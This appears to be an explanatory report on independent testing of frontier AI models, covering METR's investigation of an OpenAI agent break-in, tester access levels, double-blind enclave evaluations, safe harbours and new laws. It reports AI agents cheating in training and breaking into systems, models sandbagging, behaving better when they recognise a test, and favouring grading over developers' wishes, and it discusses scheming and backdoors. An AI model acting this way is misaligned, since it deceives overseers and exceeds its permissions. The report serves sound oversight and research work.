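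The investigators first had two days at OpenAI's offices and about 285 records of agents' actions and reasoning, which OpenAI had picked by searching for signs of the break-in. When METR pointed out that its evidence was incomplete, OpenAI invited the team back and supplied a much larger set. By the end, the investigators had spent six days there, reviewed about 1,300 records and spoken to nine OpenAI researchers. OpenAI could remove confidential information from the public report, and it allowed only 30 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning. METR said that, except where it noted otherwise, OpenAI had made no further redactions that mattered to METR's conclusions.

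The agreed scope was a more serious limit. It excluded OpenAI's planned remedies and, as quoted in *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance*, "How this behavior arose during training and how it could be addressed." METR could therefore tell the public a good deal about what had happened, but not whether OpenAI had fixed the cause.

OpenAI reported the same day that complex cheating had become more common during a training run that contributed to the main model involved, and that the training had then reinforced this behaviour. METR had not seen OpenAI's report before publication and did not try to confirm it. The explanation fits what the agents did, but OpenAI is still the only source for it.

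OpenAI had some good reasons for a narrow scope. Its own investigation was still under way, its training methods are valuable secrets, and six days would have been too little time to examine them properly. METR has since called for independent investigations that trace misbehaviour to particular training runs and check whether the planned remedies would work. According to The Decoder, METR acknowledged that a full investigation could take weeks or months.

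METR also disclosed a weakness in its own method. The records were so long that its investigators had to leave much of the reading to AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, the model behind about 5 per cent of the agents in the attack. The AI readers made mistakes and often adopted the point of view of the agents they were studying. METR did not catch any of them lying but was not confident it would have noticed. Another team using a different company's model could check the analysis if OpenAI gave them the same records.

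Evaluators also have a reason to go easy on the companies that let them in. METR wrote that it was aware its report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders after future incidents, and that this affected some editing and redaction decisions. In an earlier study of several companies, *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, METR offered participants a "silent exit" and sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solid nor central. A silent exit creates the same problem as a hidden defeat in a series of matches, because readers see only the companies that stayed. METR stood by its conclusions in both reports, and readers can allow for these pressures because METR disclosed them.

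### The argument over withholding models

Mills reported for Axios in November on debates inside Anthropic and OpenAI, drawing on more than two dozen sources familiar with them. The sources said many employees no longer believed the companies' strongest internal models could be released safely, and that the models had been difficult or impossible to control in some internal tests. Some insiders thought the problem could be solved, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. Staff were also debating whether to keep future models for internal use only.

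The sources were mostly anonymous, and "many" could mean a small share of two large workforces. But in the replies Mills quoted, neither company disputed the concern. OpenAI said it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said it might slow down or hold back even to its own disadvantage, and that it had delayed part of the training of a recent model to improve security.

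There are three main arguments for restriction. The most obvious is misuse, since an Astra model without safeguards broke into a hardened network for $168. The second is theft, because a thief who copied a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, could run it without the developer's safeguards, and each extra copy gives thieves another target. The third is that openness would help rivals. Chan and Huamani (2026) reported in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called in September for the industry to slow down. Anyone who agrees with him has a reason to keep methods that speed up research away from competitors.

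That last reason also suits a company's commercial interests. Both companies were preparing to sell shares to the public when they made some of these decisions, and Anthropic has since done so. Secrets that would speed up dangerous research elsewhere are also worth money, so outsiders can't tell which motive led to a particular redaction. A warning that a model is too dangerous to release also advertises its capabilities, though a company that withholds the model gives up sales.

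The main objection to restricting access to models is that outsiders must then trust companies' safety claims. Alan Chan of the think tank GovAI told reporters, "We can't trust them completely to tell us about the safety of models". He added in *'We can't trust them completely'* (Gioino, 2026) that published tests might not match how companies used their models internally, where safeguards were often off. OpenAI had deliberately switched off safeguards for the test that led to the Hugging Face break-in. Anthropic's models were running without the monitoring used on its public versions when they broke into three companies during tests.

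So withholding a model from the public protects people from customers who would misuse it, but not from accidents inside the company. Anthropic's spokesperson told Mills much the same thing: "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." Withholding a model also leaves fewer people able to notice a problem, and most of them work for the developer or have promised it confidentiality.

The arguments for restricting access to a model are much stronger against public release than against testing by a few outsiders. The AI Security Institute measured what Astra could do without safeguards, and this did not require giving the public that version. The risk of theft is a reason not to hand out copies of a model, but METR did its work on OpenAI's premises. Concern about rivals is harder to answer, because a tester's report can reveal valuable methods. That concern can justify redacting some details,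 but not stopping testers from saying that they disagree with the company.

In their statement on cryptography, Anthropic and OpenAI wrote that "systems earn trust by surviving repeated attempts to break them". Cryptographers can publish an algorithm for everyone to attack because a good one stays secure as long as its keys are secret. Releasing a powerful AI model in the same way is riskier, because people could use it to do harm. But the principle still supports letting more than one outside group try to make the model fail and report whether it succeeded.

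## What each kind of access lets a tester find

How hard an outsider can try to make a model fail depends on what the developer provides. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) divided what developers provide into access to the model, information about it, and time to test it. It found that outside testers often got too little of all three.

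### Outputs, internal values and retraining

With *black-box access*, a tester sends the model requests and sees only its outputs, sometimes including the reasoning it writes before it answers. *Grey-box access* adds some of the model's internal values. With *white-box access*, the tester can see all the internals and retrain the model. Authors define these terms slightly differently. Charnock and colleagues count retraining on the tester's own examples as grey-box access, and call it white-box only if the tester can also change the rule by which the model learns.

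Black-box access before release can reveal a dangerous ability that safeguards hide in the finished product. Companies train models to refuse dangerous requests and add filters that block some requests and answers. A tester who has only the product often can't tell whether the model is unable to help with an attack or is refusing to. To find out, the tester needs a *helpful-only* version, which the developer has not trained to refuse, with the filters turned off. The AI Security Institute ran Astra without its cyber safeguards for much the same reason.

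A model might also hide an ability by doing badly on purpose, which researchers call *sandbagging*. To study this, one team at the AI Security Institute trained five models, and a second team tried to identify the sandbaggers. Some of the models did badly in tests unless a condition set by the first team applied, and the others were decoys. Either kind could have distracting habits, such as overusing double negatives. The study covered ten detection methods.

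*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* reports that prompting did not reliably bring out the hidden ability, but retraining did. Training on a single correct demonstration of the task was enough to make the sandbagging models perform at full strength, so grey-box access revealed an ability that a black-box tester could have missed. Retraining sometimes improved the honest models too, so a higher score did not prove that a model had been sandbagging. This is a problem for a tester investigating deception, but less so for one measuring the most a model can do, who needs the higher score either way.

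Grey-box access can also replace thousands of trials with one. A language model writes one word or part of a word at a time, and calculates a probability for every possible next piece before it picks one. Suppose a model has a one-in-10,000 chance of starting its reply to a dangerous request with "Yes". A black-box tester would have to send the request about 30,000 times for a 95 per cent chance of seeing that reply at least once. A grey-box tester who can read the probabilities needs to send it only once. However, this method covers only the wordings the tester thinks to look up, and a model can agree to help in many other words.

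White-box access is most useful when a model behaves well because it has recognised a test. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) collects the evidence for this. Apollo, which tests AI models for deception, wrote the article with AVERI, a nonprofit that promotes auditing AI companies. In a project with OpenAI, researchers edited o3's written reasoning. When they removed passages in which the model considered that it might be in a test, its rate of covert misbehaviour rose from 13.2 to 24.2 per cent. In a separate comparison, they inserted such passages and the rate fell from 24.5 to 18.6 per cent.

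Editing the reasoning doesn't help if a model notices a test without writing that it has. Anthropic looked for this in Claude Mythos Preview using *probes*, small programs that detect a concept in a model's internal values, and a tool that puts those values into words. The model openly suspected a test in 0.8 per cent of cases, but Anthropic found internal signs of suspicion in 6.5 per cent. When Anthropic suppressed the internal signals linked with recognising a test, some kinds of misbehaviour became more common. A tester who could only read the outputs could not have discovered this.

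Probes can make mistakes, for instance by reacting to text that only resembles an exam question, so the 6.5 per cent figure is an estimate. Suppressing a signal may also disturb other parts of a model's behaviour. The results are still good evidence that testers can use white-box methods to find things they would miss by reading outputs alone. But Anthropic's own staff did this work, and Charnock and colleagues reported in January 2026 that outside testers had not yet tried white-box methods on a company's closed model.

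### Information about the model

Charnock and colleagues list four kinds of information that a developer can share, and describe how much testers would learn at different levels of disclosure:

| Kind of information | Minimal disclosure | Full disclosure |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Topics and sources the developer left out | Detailed make-up of the data and how the developer filtered it |
| How the product runs | Its standing instructions and the tools it can use | Design of the software that lets the model act as an agent |
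| The developer's own tests | General statements about the results | Complete reports and transcripts |
| Safeguards | A list of them | The exact points at which filters act, and the examples behind the model's refusals |

These details change how a tester interprets a result. If a model won't answer a dangerous question, the tester may learn from its standing instructions that the company told it not to. With minimal disclosure, a tester can still have to take a lot on trust. For example, OpenAI once assured METR that the company's internal results did not contradict METR's findings, which was useful, but METR could not check it.

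Information about a model can't replace access to it. A *backdoor* is a hidden fault that makes a model misbehave when its input contains a secret trigger. If the trigger is a sequence of five words from a vocabulary of 50,000, there are about 3 × 10²³ possibilities, so a black-box tester has practically no chance of finding it by trial and error. Charnock and colleagues think black-box testers would find backdoors very hard to detect even if they had all the training data, but that white-box access would make it easier.

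### Time, and a version that stays the same

In September 2025 Apollo and the AI Security Institute had less than a week to evaluate Claude Sonnet 4.5. Other companies reported allowing longer. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that compares AI companies' safety practices, published the longest period each company said it had given any outside tester before release. This was two to three weeks for OpenAI's GPT-5, three to five weeks for Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro, and more than five weeks for xAI's Grok 4, though xAI did not name the testers. Other testers of these models may have had less time.

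Charnock and colleagues set the minimum at 20 business days, or about four weeks, following the European Union's code of practice. They write that in one to three weeks, testers can run existing tests and find obvious faults, but usually can't design new tests or repeat ones that went wrong. With a short deadline, researchers might have missed KataGo's most serious fault, the ring trap, which they found only with their second attacker.

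A longer test takes more of the developer's staff time and may delay a release. Developers also keep changing a model in the last weeks before release, so a test that starts a month early may cover a different model from the one customers get. Anthropic handled this by comparing outsiders' findings on early snapshots of Claude Sonnet 4.5 with its own results on the snapshots and the final version. OpenAI gave GPT-5 testers both early versions and release candidates. xAI said it released the same version that had gone through the final round of safety tests.

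Testers need to know exactly which version of a model they are testing and to keep access to it after newer versions replace it. Otherwise, when a second team gets a different result, nobody can tell whether the first team made a mistake or the model changed. The two models called o3 caused this kind of confusion. Fixed versions also make it harder for a developer that tests several variants to present the best result as that of the one it sells.

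A developer could identify a model version by publishing a digital fingerprint of its weights. In *Attestable Audits*, Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues went further and built a prototype that lets users verify that the model they are using passed an audit.

### Three levels of access

Charnock and colleagues combined model access, information and time into three *access levels*, each of which includes everything in the one before:

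| | AL1 | AL2 | AL3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Black-box, with written reasoning, a helpful-only version and the option to turn filters off | Output probabilities, and retraining on the tester's own data | All internal values, and retraining by the tester's own rules |
| Information | Mostly minimal, with more about safeguards | How the developer ran its own tests, and the product's settings | Full test reports and a detailed breakdown of the training data |
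| Time | At least 20 business days | At least 20 business days | More than 20 business days |
| Suggested use | Minor updates and low-risk models | Models with much greater abilities | Step changes in ability, or releases that depend on the result |

The testers of Claude Sonnet 4.5 had too little time to reach even AL1, which sounds basic. The authors think companies could offer AL2 today, with good grounds, since developers have already provided retraining and output probabilities on separate occasions. However, the levels are based on public reports, and companies may have given some testers more access than they disclosed.

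### Testing Gemini with hidden questions

Outside tests usually require one side to take a risk. If a tester uses the developer's online service, the developer receives the questions and may end up training later models on them. If the tester runs the model on its own machines, the developer must hand over the weights. Google DeepMind and four partners tried to avoid both risks in a test of Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small, cheap model. They announced the test in August 2026, and *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) explained how it worked.

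The test took place in a *secure enclave*, protected computer hardware in which two parties can run a joint test without seeing each other's secrets. The chip encrypts everything in the computer's memory, so even the operator of the data centre can't read it. It also produces an *attestation*, a signed fingerprint of the software it is running, so people elsewhere can check that it matches what they agreed to.

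Each participant had a different role:

- Google DeepMind brought the model's weights and the code that runs it. The enclave was a machine in Google's cloud.
- MLCommons, a consortium that maintains a safety test called AILuminate, supplied questions that no model had ever processed. They covered weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, hate speech, self-harm and violent crime.
- AVERI put these questions to the model and graded its answers.
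- OpenMined, a nonprofit, supplied PySyft, the software through which the two sides submitted and approved their code.
- Singapore's AI Safety Institute ran a second test with its own private questions about content that would be harmful in Singapore.

Trask and colleagues describe the procedure as follows:

1. The developer and the tester agree to work together, and one of them starts the enclave and pays for it. That party can switch the enclave off but has no other special powers.
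2. Each party requests the attestation and compares it with the software it expects.
3. If their code has to fit together closely, they exchange dummy versions of the model and the questions to practise with.
4. The developer uploads the model and the tester uploads the questions, along with the code that each wants to run.
5. Each party reads the other's code, in which the owner may have blacked out secret parts, and approves or rejects it.
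6. Once both have approved, the enclave runs the code and sends the results to whichever party they have agreed on.

The blacked-out code is the difficult part, because it could copy the questions and send them to the developer. To prevent this, the hidden parts may use only steps from an approved list, none of which can send data out of the enclave. This works because even very secret code consists of elementary steps that are not secret, such as adding two lists of numbers. A program checks that the hidden parts use only approved steps, so the tester can approve the code without reading all of it.

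In the pilot, only AVERI could decrypt the questions and answers. Nobody published a score, but *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* reports that AVERI afterwards gave Google a confidential report with its observations and some small-scale figures.

The participants disclosed where the pilot fell short of the design. Running Gemini entirely on open-source components would have been too much work, so the pilot still used some Google code that AVERI could neither inspect nor check against the approved list. Outsiders could not rebuild the enclave's operating system and confirm that it matched the published source code. Google's own services also signed and verified the attestation.

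These gaps matter more because of Google's position. Enclaves are meant to protect customers from a dishonest data-centre operator, who would normally have to collude with the chip's manufacturer to get at the data. Here Google was the operator, but it had also agreed not to see the questions and helped to verify the enclave. Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026) wrote in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* that "Google cannot see the evaluator's test prompts". That is probably true, but believing it requires some trust in Google. Google had little reason to cheat when the model was already on sale and no public score was at stake. A test that decided whether a company could release its best model would need stronger guarantees.

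The procedure also leaves some doubt about which model was in the enclave, because AVERI couldn't see the weights and no step compares the uploaded model with the one Google's customers use. AVERI's access was also black-box. The enclave kept the questions secret, but it didn't help AVERI find sandbagging or notice whether Gemini had recognised a test.

The pilot was still an advance on a 2024 trial with Anthropic and the UK institute, which used only public material and so put neither side's secrets at risk, according to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*. Encryption should add less than 5 per cent to the computing required, a figure that Trask and colleagues took from Nvidia's account of the chip. They found legal agreements and code review to be the bigger obstacle. However, Flash-Lite ran on a single chip, and the group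 has not yet tried the method on the many linked machines that the largest models need.

### Apollo's case for looking further inside

Apollo wants white-box access to become routine for outsiders who test whether people could lose control of a model. It argues that if a company suppresses a model's recognition of tests during its own experiments, outside testers should be able to do the same. It proposes a general rule of parity, under which outside testers get every kind of access the company's own testers used, unless the company can show that outsiders don't need a particular kind. Parity is practical because the company has already built the tools, but it does little good if the company's own testing is poor.

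Apollo Research's *We need 3rd party Training-Run Assessments* (2026) also calls for outsiders to examine how a company trained a model. The concern is *scheming*, in which a model secretly pursues goals that its developers did not intend. A scheming model could pass every test of the finished version if it chose its moments well and nobody could follow its reasoning. Earlier in training it might have been easier to catch. Apollo suggests three kinds of review:

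- In a checkpoint evaluation, outsiders test versions of the model that the developer saved during training.
- In a data inspection, they look at the examples and tasks the model learned from and at how the developer scored its attempts.
- In a process review, they read a record of the problems the developer noticed during training and what it changed in response.

The third is meant to catch a model that has learned to hide its intentions instead of changing them. This may happen when a developer repeatedly responds to alarming reasoning by training the model on nicer-looking reasoning, even if each correction is sensible.

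Apollo says it is very uncertain whether scheming is easier to detect during training. *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* describes an experiment in which Apollo tested versions of o3 saved during a training run. In one scenario about breaking a promise, a late version acted on its prediction of what would earn a good grade, rather than on its developers' wishes, 87 per cent of the time, compared with 40 per cent for an earlier version. Testing saved versions can therefore show how a tendency develops. But this tendency was stronger in the late version, so the experiment does not show that a dangerous tendency can appear and then become hidden. The case for data inspections is simpler, because outsiders with the training records could check OpenAI's explanation of the Hugging Face break-in.

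### Secrets and costs

Many developers hesitate to grant deep access because of security concerns, as Bucknall, Trager and Osborne note in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025). Their fears are realistic. Charnock and colleagues explain that output probabilities can reveal details of a model's size and design, and that a malicious tester could use a helpful-only version to plan a cyberattack. Testers who work for several rival companies may also unintentionally carry ideas from one company to another.

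Apollo divides the company secrets that testers might learn into two types. Some, such as training data, are valuable mainly in bulk, and a company can protect them by keeping the work on its own machines and limiting how much testers can copy. Others, such as a trick in the model's design, fit into a sentence or two, so once a tester knows one, the company has to rely on a confidentiality agreement. Apollo suggests starting by giving testers access to old training runs, or to the data from a short stretch of training during which the model's behaviour changed. It also points out that chip factories already handle the designs of competing customers. This is a closer parallel than its other example, financial auditors, because a rival could use those designs.

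Safeguards also take up experienced staff time, which some companies may not be able to spare. Apollo doesn't expect reviews of training to delay releases, because they can run while training continues, but someone at the company would still have to prepare the records and answer questions. Although Apollo intends to carry out such reviews itself, it doubts that they would help developers much with debugging, since developers already look hard for faults that harm their products.

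In *Strengthening safety with external testing*, OpenAI says it asked outsiders to review its methods and evidence for some large worst-case experiments instead of running their own tests. It did this because few organisations outside the big laboratories have the necessary equipment and skills. The reviewers pointed out gaps, which OpenAI says it addressed. Such a review is reasonable for experiments on that scale, but it is not independent testing, because the company chooses what to try.

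### Four levels of assurance

Access levels describe what a tester can use. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four *AI Assurance Levels*, which describe how far readers can rely on an audit without trusting the company. Miles Brundage, the lead author, runs AVERI.

- At AAL-1, auditors examine a particular system for a limited time and rely heavily on what the company tells them. The paper places the best current work here.
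- At AAL-2, they see more private information, depend less on the company's statements and consider risks across the whole company.
- At AAL-3, they take still less on trust, but the paper does not consider this feasible yet.
- At AAL-4, they check continuously and can rule out any significant deception by the company. This isn't feasible yet either.

Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 for all developers of the most advanced models, and AAL-2 soon for the leading ones. *Toward Consistent Auditing of AI* sets a one-year target for AAL-2 and says such audits would reveal negligence, cherry-picked results and differences between a company's policies and its behaviour.

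A tester with AL3 access could see every internal value in a model and still not learn whether thieves could steal the weights or whether managers had ignored a warning. An auditor might find out from records and staff interviews without examining the model, but an auditor who read only the records could miss a backdoor. High assurance therefore usually requires deep access, but it also requires choosing the right things to examine and checking what the company says.

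Brundage and colleagues add that an audit can become misleading within days or weeks as a company changes its systems, so each one should state the conditions under which it no longer applies. They also want someone to oversee the auditors, because a company could otherwise look for an auditor willing to award it a high level.

### When access becomes evidence

In September 2026, after key AI companies had committed to giving evaluators access, the think tank Brookings published *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence*, an article on how to make outside evaluations useful. The title states the article's argument, which is important because a tester with excellent access may still run too few trials, ask the wrong questions or have no right to publish the answers.

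*Audit Cards* (2025) found that most published evaluations omitted important facts readers need to judge them, such as the testers' conflicts of interest and what access they had. According to the Future of Life Institute's comparison, the outside testers of Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro chose their own methods, but Google's staff rated how serious the findings were and wrote the reports, without naming the testers.

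Governments have begun to say what a good test report should contain. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, from Canada's innovation ministry (ISED), calls for enough detail to let others interpret a test and, where feasible, repeat it. According to the AI Security Institute, members of an international network of testing bodies agree that evaluators should decide a test's purpose before running it.

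The double-blind pilot did better than many evaluations in some respects. AVERI graded the answers itself, and *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* reports that AVERI took no payment for the work. It refuses cash from the leading AI companies, though it accepts free use of models from several of them, including Google DeepMind. The technical report also describes the set-up and its weaknesses in detail.

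The pilot is good evidence that two organisations can run a real test in an enclave. It is fairly good evidence that the questions stayed secret, though this still depends on trusting Google. It gives the public no evidence about whether Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite is safe, because only AVERI and Google know how the model did. Brookings' objection therefore applies fully to the pilot as a test of Gemini.

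To interpret a published score, readers would have needed to know the number of questions, the grading standards and the exact version of the model. If AVERI had asked 600 questions and found no harmful answers, for example, the rule of three would put the model's failure rate on similar questions below one in 200. Readers would still have had to trust AVERI's grading, because the questions must stay secret to be reusable. A second evaluator could grade the same answers under the same confidentiality terms and publish how often it agreed with AVERI.

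## Rules that would keep testing open

AVERI could test Gemini in an enclave because Google agreed to it. Most outside researchers have no such agreement and use AI models under the same terms of service as any other customer. A company can use those terms to stop a test or prevent a tester from publishing while the model is still on sale.

### A ban on publishing benchmarks

Database companies did this decades earlier. In the early 1980s David DeWitt, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin, and two colleagues wrote a set of standard tasks for databases, timed several systems on them, and published the results with the products' names. Oracle's was very slow. The university did not fire DeWitt, although he recalled in *DB Test Pioneer Makes History* (Dyck, 2002) that Oracle's chief executive, Larry Ellison, telephoned the head of his department and said, "You have to fire this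 guy."

According to Databricks' *Eliminating the DeWitt Clause for Database Benchmarking* (2021), Oracle responded by adding a clause that forbade people to publish benchmarks of its database. Other vendors soon copied this *DeWitt clause*. DeWitt told Dyck that IBM still had no such clause in 2002.

Microsoft's version of the DeWitt clause required customers to get the company's written approval before disclosing any benchmark result for SQL Server. ITPro Today's *The Devil's in the DeWitt Clause* gives the vendors' defence, which is that the clause stops people from spreading bad results after setting up a database badly, whether by accident or on purpose. This is a real problem, and a Stockfish developer made much the same complaint about DeepMind's 2017 chess match. But DeepMind responded by playing again with better settings, whereas a DeWitt clause suppresses careful tests along with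 careless ones and lets the vendor choose which results to approve.

DeWitt published anyway, and he wrote in *The Wisconsin Benchmark* that vendors then began to issue their own figures with each new release and had to fix the faults he had exposed. The large speed differences he had seen in 1983 gradually disappeared. He thought the vendors had wasted some time on these "benchmark wars" but that customers had clearly gained. For their next benchmarks, he and his colleagues tested only one system at a time to avoid another fight, and the vendors ignored the results. DeWitt was judging his own work, but he was frank about its flaws, such as testing a database with only one user.

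Some vendors have since dropped their clauses, including Databricks in 2021. According to Dicken's *Transparency in benchmarking*, the database company PlanetScale now lets people publish benchmarks of its finished products if they disclose everything needed to repeat the test and let PlanetScale benchmark theirs in return. This answers the complaint about bad settings much better, because anyone who distrusts a result can run the test again.

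### Terms of service for AI

A DeWitt clause stops a customer from publishing test results, but a customer with a copy of the database can keep testing it in private. A company that runs an AI model on its own computers can also end the testing by closing the tester's account.

*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) compared the policies of seven AI companies and found that the terms of popular systems banned much of what safety testers do, such as bypassing a model's safeguards or making it produce hate speech. The companies wrote these rules to prevent misuse, and a researcher's request can look exactly like a criminal's. But the rules also let the companies close a researcher's account without giving a reason, or even sue the researcher.

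Longpre and colleagues knew of suspensions during public-interest research at OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney. In one case, an artist found that Midjourney's image generator could reproduce other people's work, and the company repeatedly suspended the artist's account without warning. Midjourney wrote in its terms that if users knowingly infringed someone's intellectual property and this cost the company money, "we're going to come find You and collect that money from You". The company had a fair reason not to pay for its customers' infringements, but a tester has to make a model copy pictures to show that it does so.

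The authors and their colleagues said that such risks had led researchers to choose milder topics, delay publication or share results only with people they knew. Researchers did much of their testing on Meta's Llama 2, because they could download it and did not need an account. This evidence comes from informal conversations, and the authors acknowledged that it left out anyone who had given up on such research. They also said that OpenAI often enforced its rules loosely. It is therefore hard to tell how much research the terms prevented.

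### The safe harbour proposal

A *safe harbour* is a promise not to sue or ban researchers who test a system in good faith under stated rules. Longpre and colleagues proposed that companies make two commitments:

- The legal commitment is not to sue. The company would treat the research as authorised under US computer-crime law and waive any terms of service that forbade it.
- The technical commitment is to make all reasonable efforts not to penalise researchers' accounts. The company would hear appeals and reinstate anyone it had suspended wrongly.

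In return, researchers would report flaws promptly, avoid harming users or their data, and keep the details private for an agreed period, usually 90 days.

Criminals posing as researchers would not be a serious problem for the legal commitment, because it would depend on what people did, not on who they said they were. A company could still sue anyone who broke the rules. Longpre and colleagues insisted that the company should not be the sole judge of good faith, a power that Meta and Anthropic had reserved for themselves.

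The technical commitment is harder to keep, because a company may have to decide whether to block an account before it knows what the user will do with the answers. Longpre and colleagues suggested that universities or other trusted bodies could approve researchers in advance and take responsibility for any misuse. The company could instead rely on appeals. For a model as good at hacking as Astra, approval in advance seems much safer, because an appeal comes after any harm.

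A safe harbour has limits even if a company keeps its word. The company can give up its own right to sue, but it cannot protect a researcher from criminal charges. The proposal also does not help anyone test a model that the company has not released.

In 2025 Longpre and other researchers also proposed what should happen after someone finds a flaw. Researchers would use a standard report form, and companies would accept reports of all kinds of flaws, not only security holes. A shared system would pass each report to everyone affected. This would be useful because a trick that works on one company's model often works on others, just as the ring trap worked on several Go programs.

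### What companies have adopted

OpenAI read an early draft of the 2024 proposal and extended its safe harbour to academic research on model safety, though the authors thought the wording was still ambiguous. In March 2024 more than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter supporting the idea. But Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025), by some of the same authors, said no major developer yet offered comprehensive protection.

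In January 2026 HackerOne (2026), whose customers invite outsiders to look for security flaws in their systems, announced a standard safe harbour for AI research. Companies that adopt it promise not to sue researchers, to grant them limited exemptions from the terms of service, and to support them if someone else sues over authorised work. This covers most of the legal commitment, but the announcement did not mention account suspensions or name any company that had adopted the standard.

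CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research* reported that OpenAI and Anthropic generally kept tighter control of outside security research. OpenAI selects the members of its testing network and commissions their work, as little as five to ten hours a year for some. Anthropic says it fully supports researchers' right to publish and asks only to coordinate the timing.

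Anthropic also asks researchers to do no more than they need to prove that a vulnerability exists. This makes sense for ordinary security flaws, because one break-in proves the flaw is there. It would be a poor rule for testing how a model behaves, because a tester has to make many requests to find out whether the model gives dangerous help once in ten requests or once in 10,000.

### What the law requires

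The most detailed rules on outside testing are in a voluntary European Union code that helps companies show they comply with the EU's AI Act. The *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) requires companies that sign it to have qualified independent evaluators test their most powerful models as part of the risk assessment before release. Signatories must give the evaluators adequate access, information, computing power and time, and may not store or study the test questions without permission.

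A company can skip the outside evaluation only if the model is about as safe as one that has already passed a full assessment, or if the company searches and finds no qualified evaluator. In the second case, it must allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

After release, the code works much like a safe harbour. Companies must give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the most capable version on the market and to the version with the fewest safeguards. They may not retaliate by legal or technical means against evaluators who follow the rules, and they can't normally delay publication by more than 30 business days. However, these rules protect only evaluators the company has accepted, not everyone who opens an account. They also cover only models on the market, so they would not have given anyone access to the models that found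 weaknesses in cryptography.

Illinois has gone furthest in the United States. Governor JB Pritzker signed its law, SB 315, on 6 July 2026 (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). Its main duties apply to developers that have more than $500 million in annual revenue and train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. From January 2028, these developers must hire an independent auditor every year.

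The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires an audit of each developer, but the audit might not include any new tests of the developer's models. Each developer must publish a safety framework and follow it, and the auditor checks whether it did. A developer that promised weak tests and ran them as promised could therefore do well in the audit. But the audit also covers compliance with a ban on materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, so the auditor may have to check whether the developer's safety claims were true. The ban exempts reasonable statements made in good faith.

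The fines are small for companies of this size. A first violation carries a fine of up to $1 million, which is 0.2 per cent of annual revenue for a developer with $500 million, and each later one carries up to $3 million. A bad audit report might worry the developer more, since it has to publish a redacted copy within 30 days.

California and New York have laws similar to Illinois's, but theirs don't require independent audits. According to WSGR Data Advisor, Illinois will accept compliance with a federal standard in place of its own only if that standard also requires independent audits.

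No such federal law exists. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* described three major proposals that were before Congress in early December 2026. Each would set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws. One, a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act, would place government evaluators inside AI companies.

Federal testing is voluntary, and the public knows little about it. In August, Axios reported that the White House would not publish its updated testing framework. In *The White House’s Secret AI Testing Framework Threatens Trust and Innovation*, a commentary for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londoño (2026) objected that people would not know which companies took part, who tested the models or what counted as passing, so independent scholars could not check the process. He accepted that the government should withhold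 details that could help an attacker, but saw no reason to hide its definitions and criteria.

This criticism is persuasive because the government could publish a pass mark without revealing the questions. A secret test may still protect the public by catching a dangerous model, but it gives people little reason to believe a company's safety claim.

### Who chooses, who pays and who publishes

Each of these arrangements gives the tester some independence and leaves the company some control:

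| Arrangement | Who chooses the tester | Who pays | Who decides what to publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU code, before release | The company, from qualified outsiders | Not specified, but the company supplies access and resources | The evaluator, within confidentiality agreements |
| EU code, after release | The company, by criteria it publishes | Not specified, but access is free | The evaluator, after a delay of up to 30 business days in most cases |
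| Illinois audit | The company | The company | The company, which may redact the auditor's report |
| Safe harbour | Researchers choose themselves | Researchers or their funders | The researcher, after an agreed delay |

Illinois bars auditors and developers from having a financial interest in each other, and bars payment that depends on the result. But a company can still replace a strict auditor with a more lenient one the following year, and every auditor will know that. The EU code requires evaluators to have no financial dependence on the company. A single fee might not count as dependence, but earning most of its income from one company would surely disqualify an evaluator.

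AVERI avoids the problem by taking no cash from the leading AI companies or their executives. It does accept free credits for using models from Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, OpenAI and Thinking Machines Lab. These are less of a risk because AVERI can't pay salaries with them, but a company could still withdraw its credits to punish a critical report.

Gifts from other donors may not be enough to pay for yearly audits of every large developer. *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* reports that AVERI's head, Miles Brundage, has suggested that companies could pay into a common fund, or that "auditees can pay but not select". He cited financial auditing as a warning of what happens when auditors come to depend on their clients' money.

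The second suggestion seems more practical. A state agency could keep a list of qualified auditors, assign one to each company and send the company the bill. Illinois already lets its agency charge large developers for the cost of administering the law. With so few qualified auditors, some would have conflicts of interest or lack the right skills, so a company should be able to object to an auditor if it gives its reasons.

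Publication is the weakest part of the Illinois law. The developer redacts the audit report and must describe and justify its redactions, but the law guarantees only a redacted copy, even to the state. In its work at Anthropic, METR could tell readers whether its findings depended on evidence that Anthropic had removed, which was a useful safeguard. Illinois could give every auditor the same right with almost no added burden.

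### When a company withdraws a model

Testers who are well protected still need access to the model. Longpre and colleagues write that researchers need continued access to a model that does not change, and that companies rarely provide it. After a company withdraws a model, outsiders cannot check earlier results, try newly discovered attacks on it, or properly measure whether its successor is safer.

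In March 2023 OpenAI gave users three days' notice that it would withdraw Codex, a model for writing code. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan of Princeton University pointed out that about 100 academic papers had used it. After complaints, OpenAI kept Codex available through its programme for researchers. OpenAI could evidently keep an old model running for a small group, but researchers had to rely on the company's goodwill.

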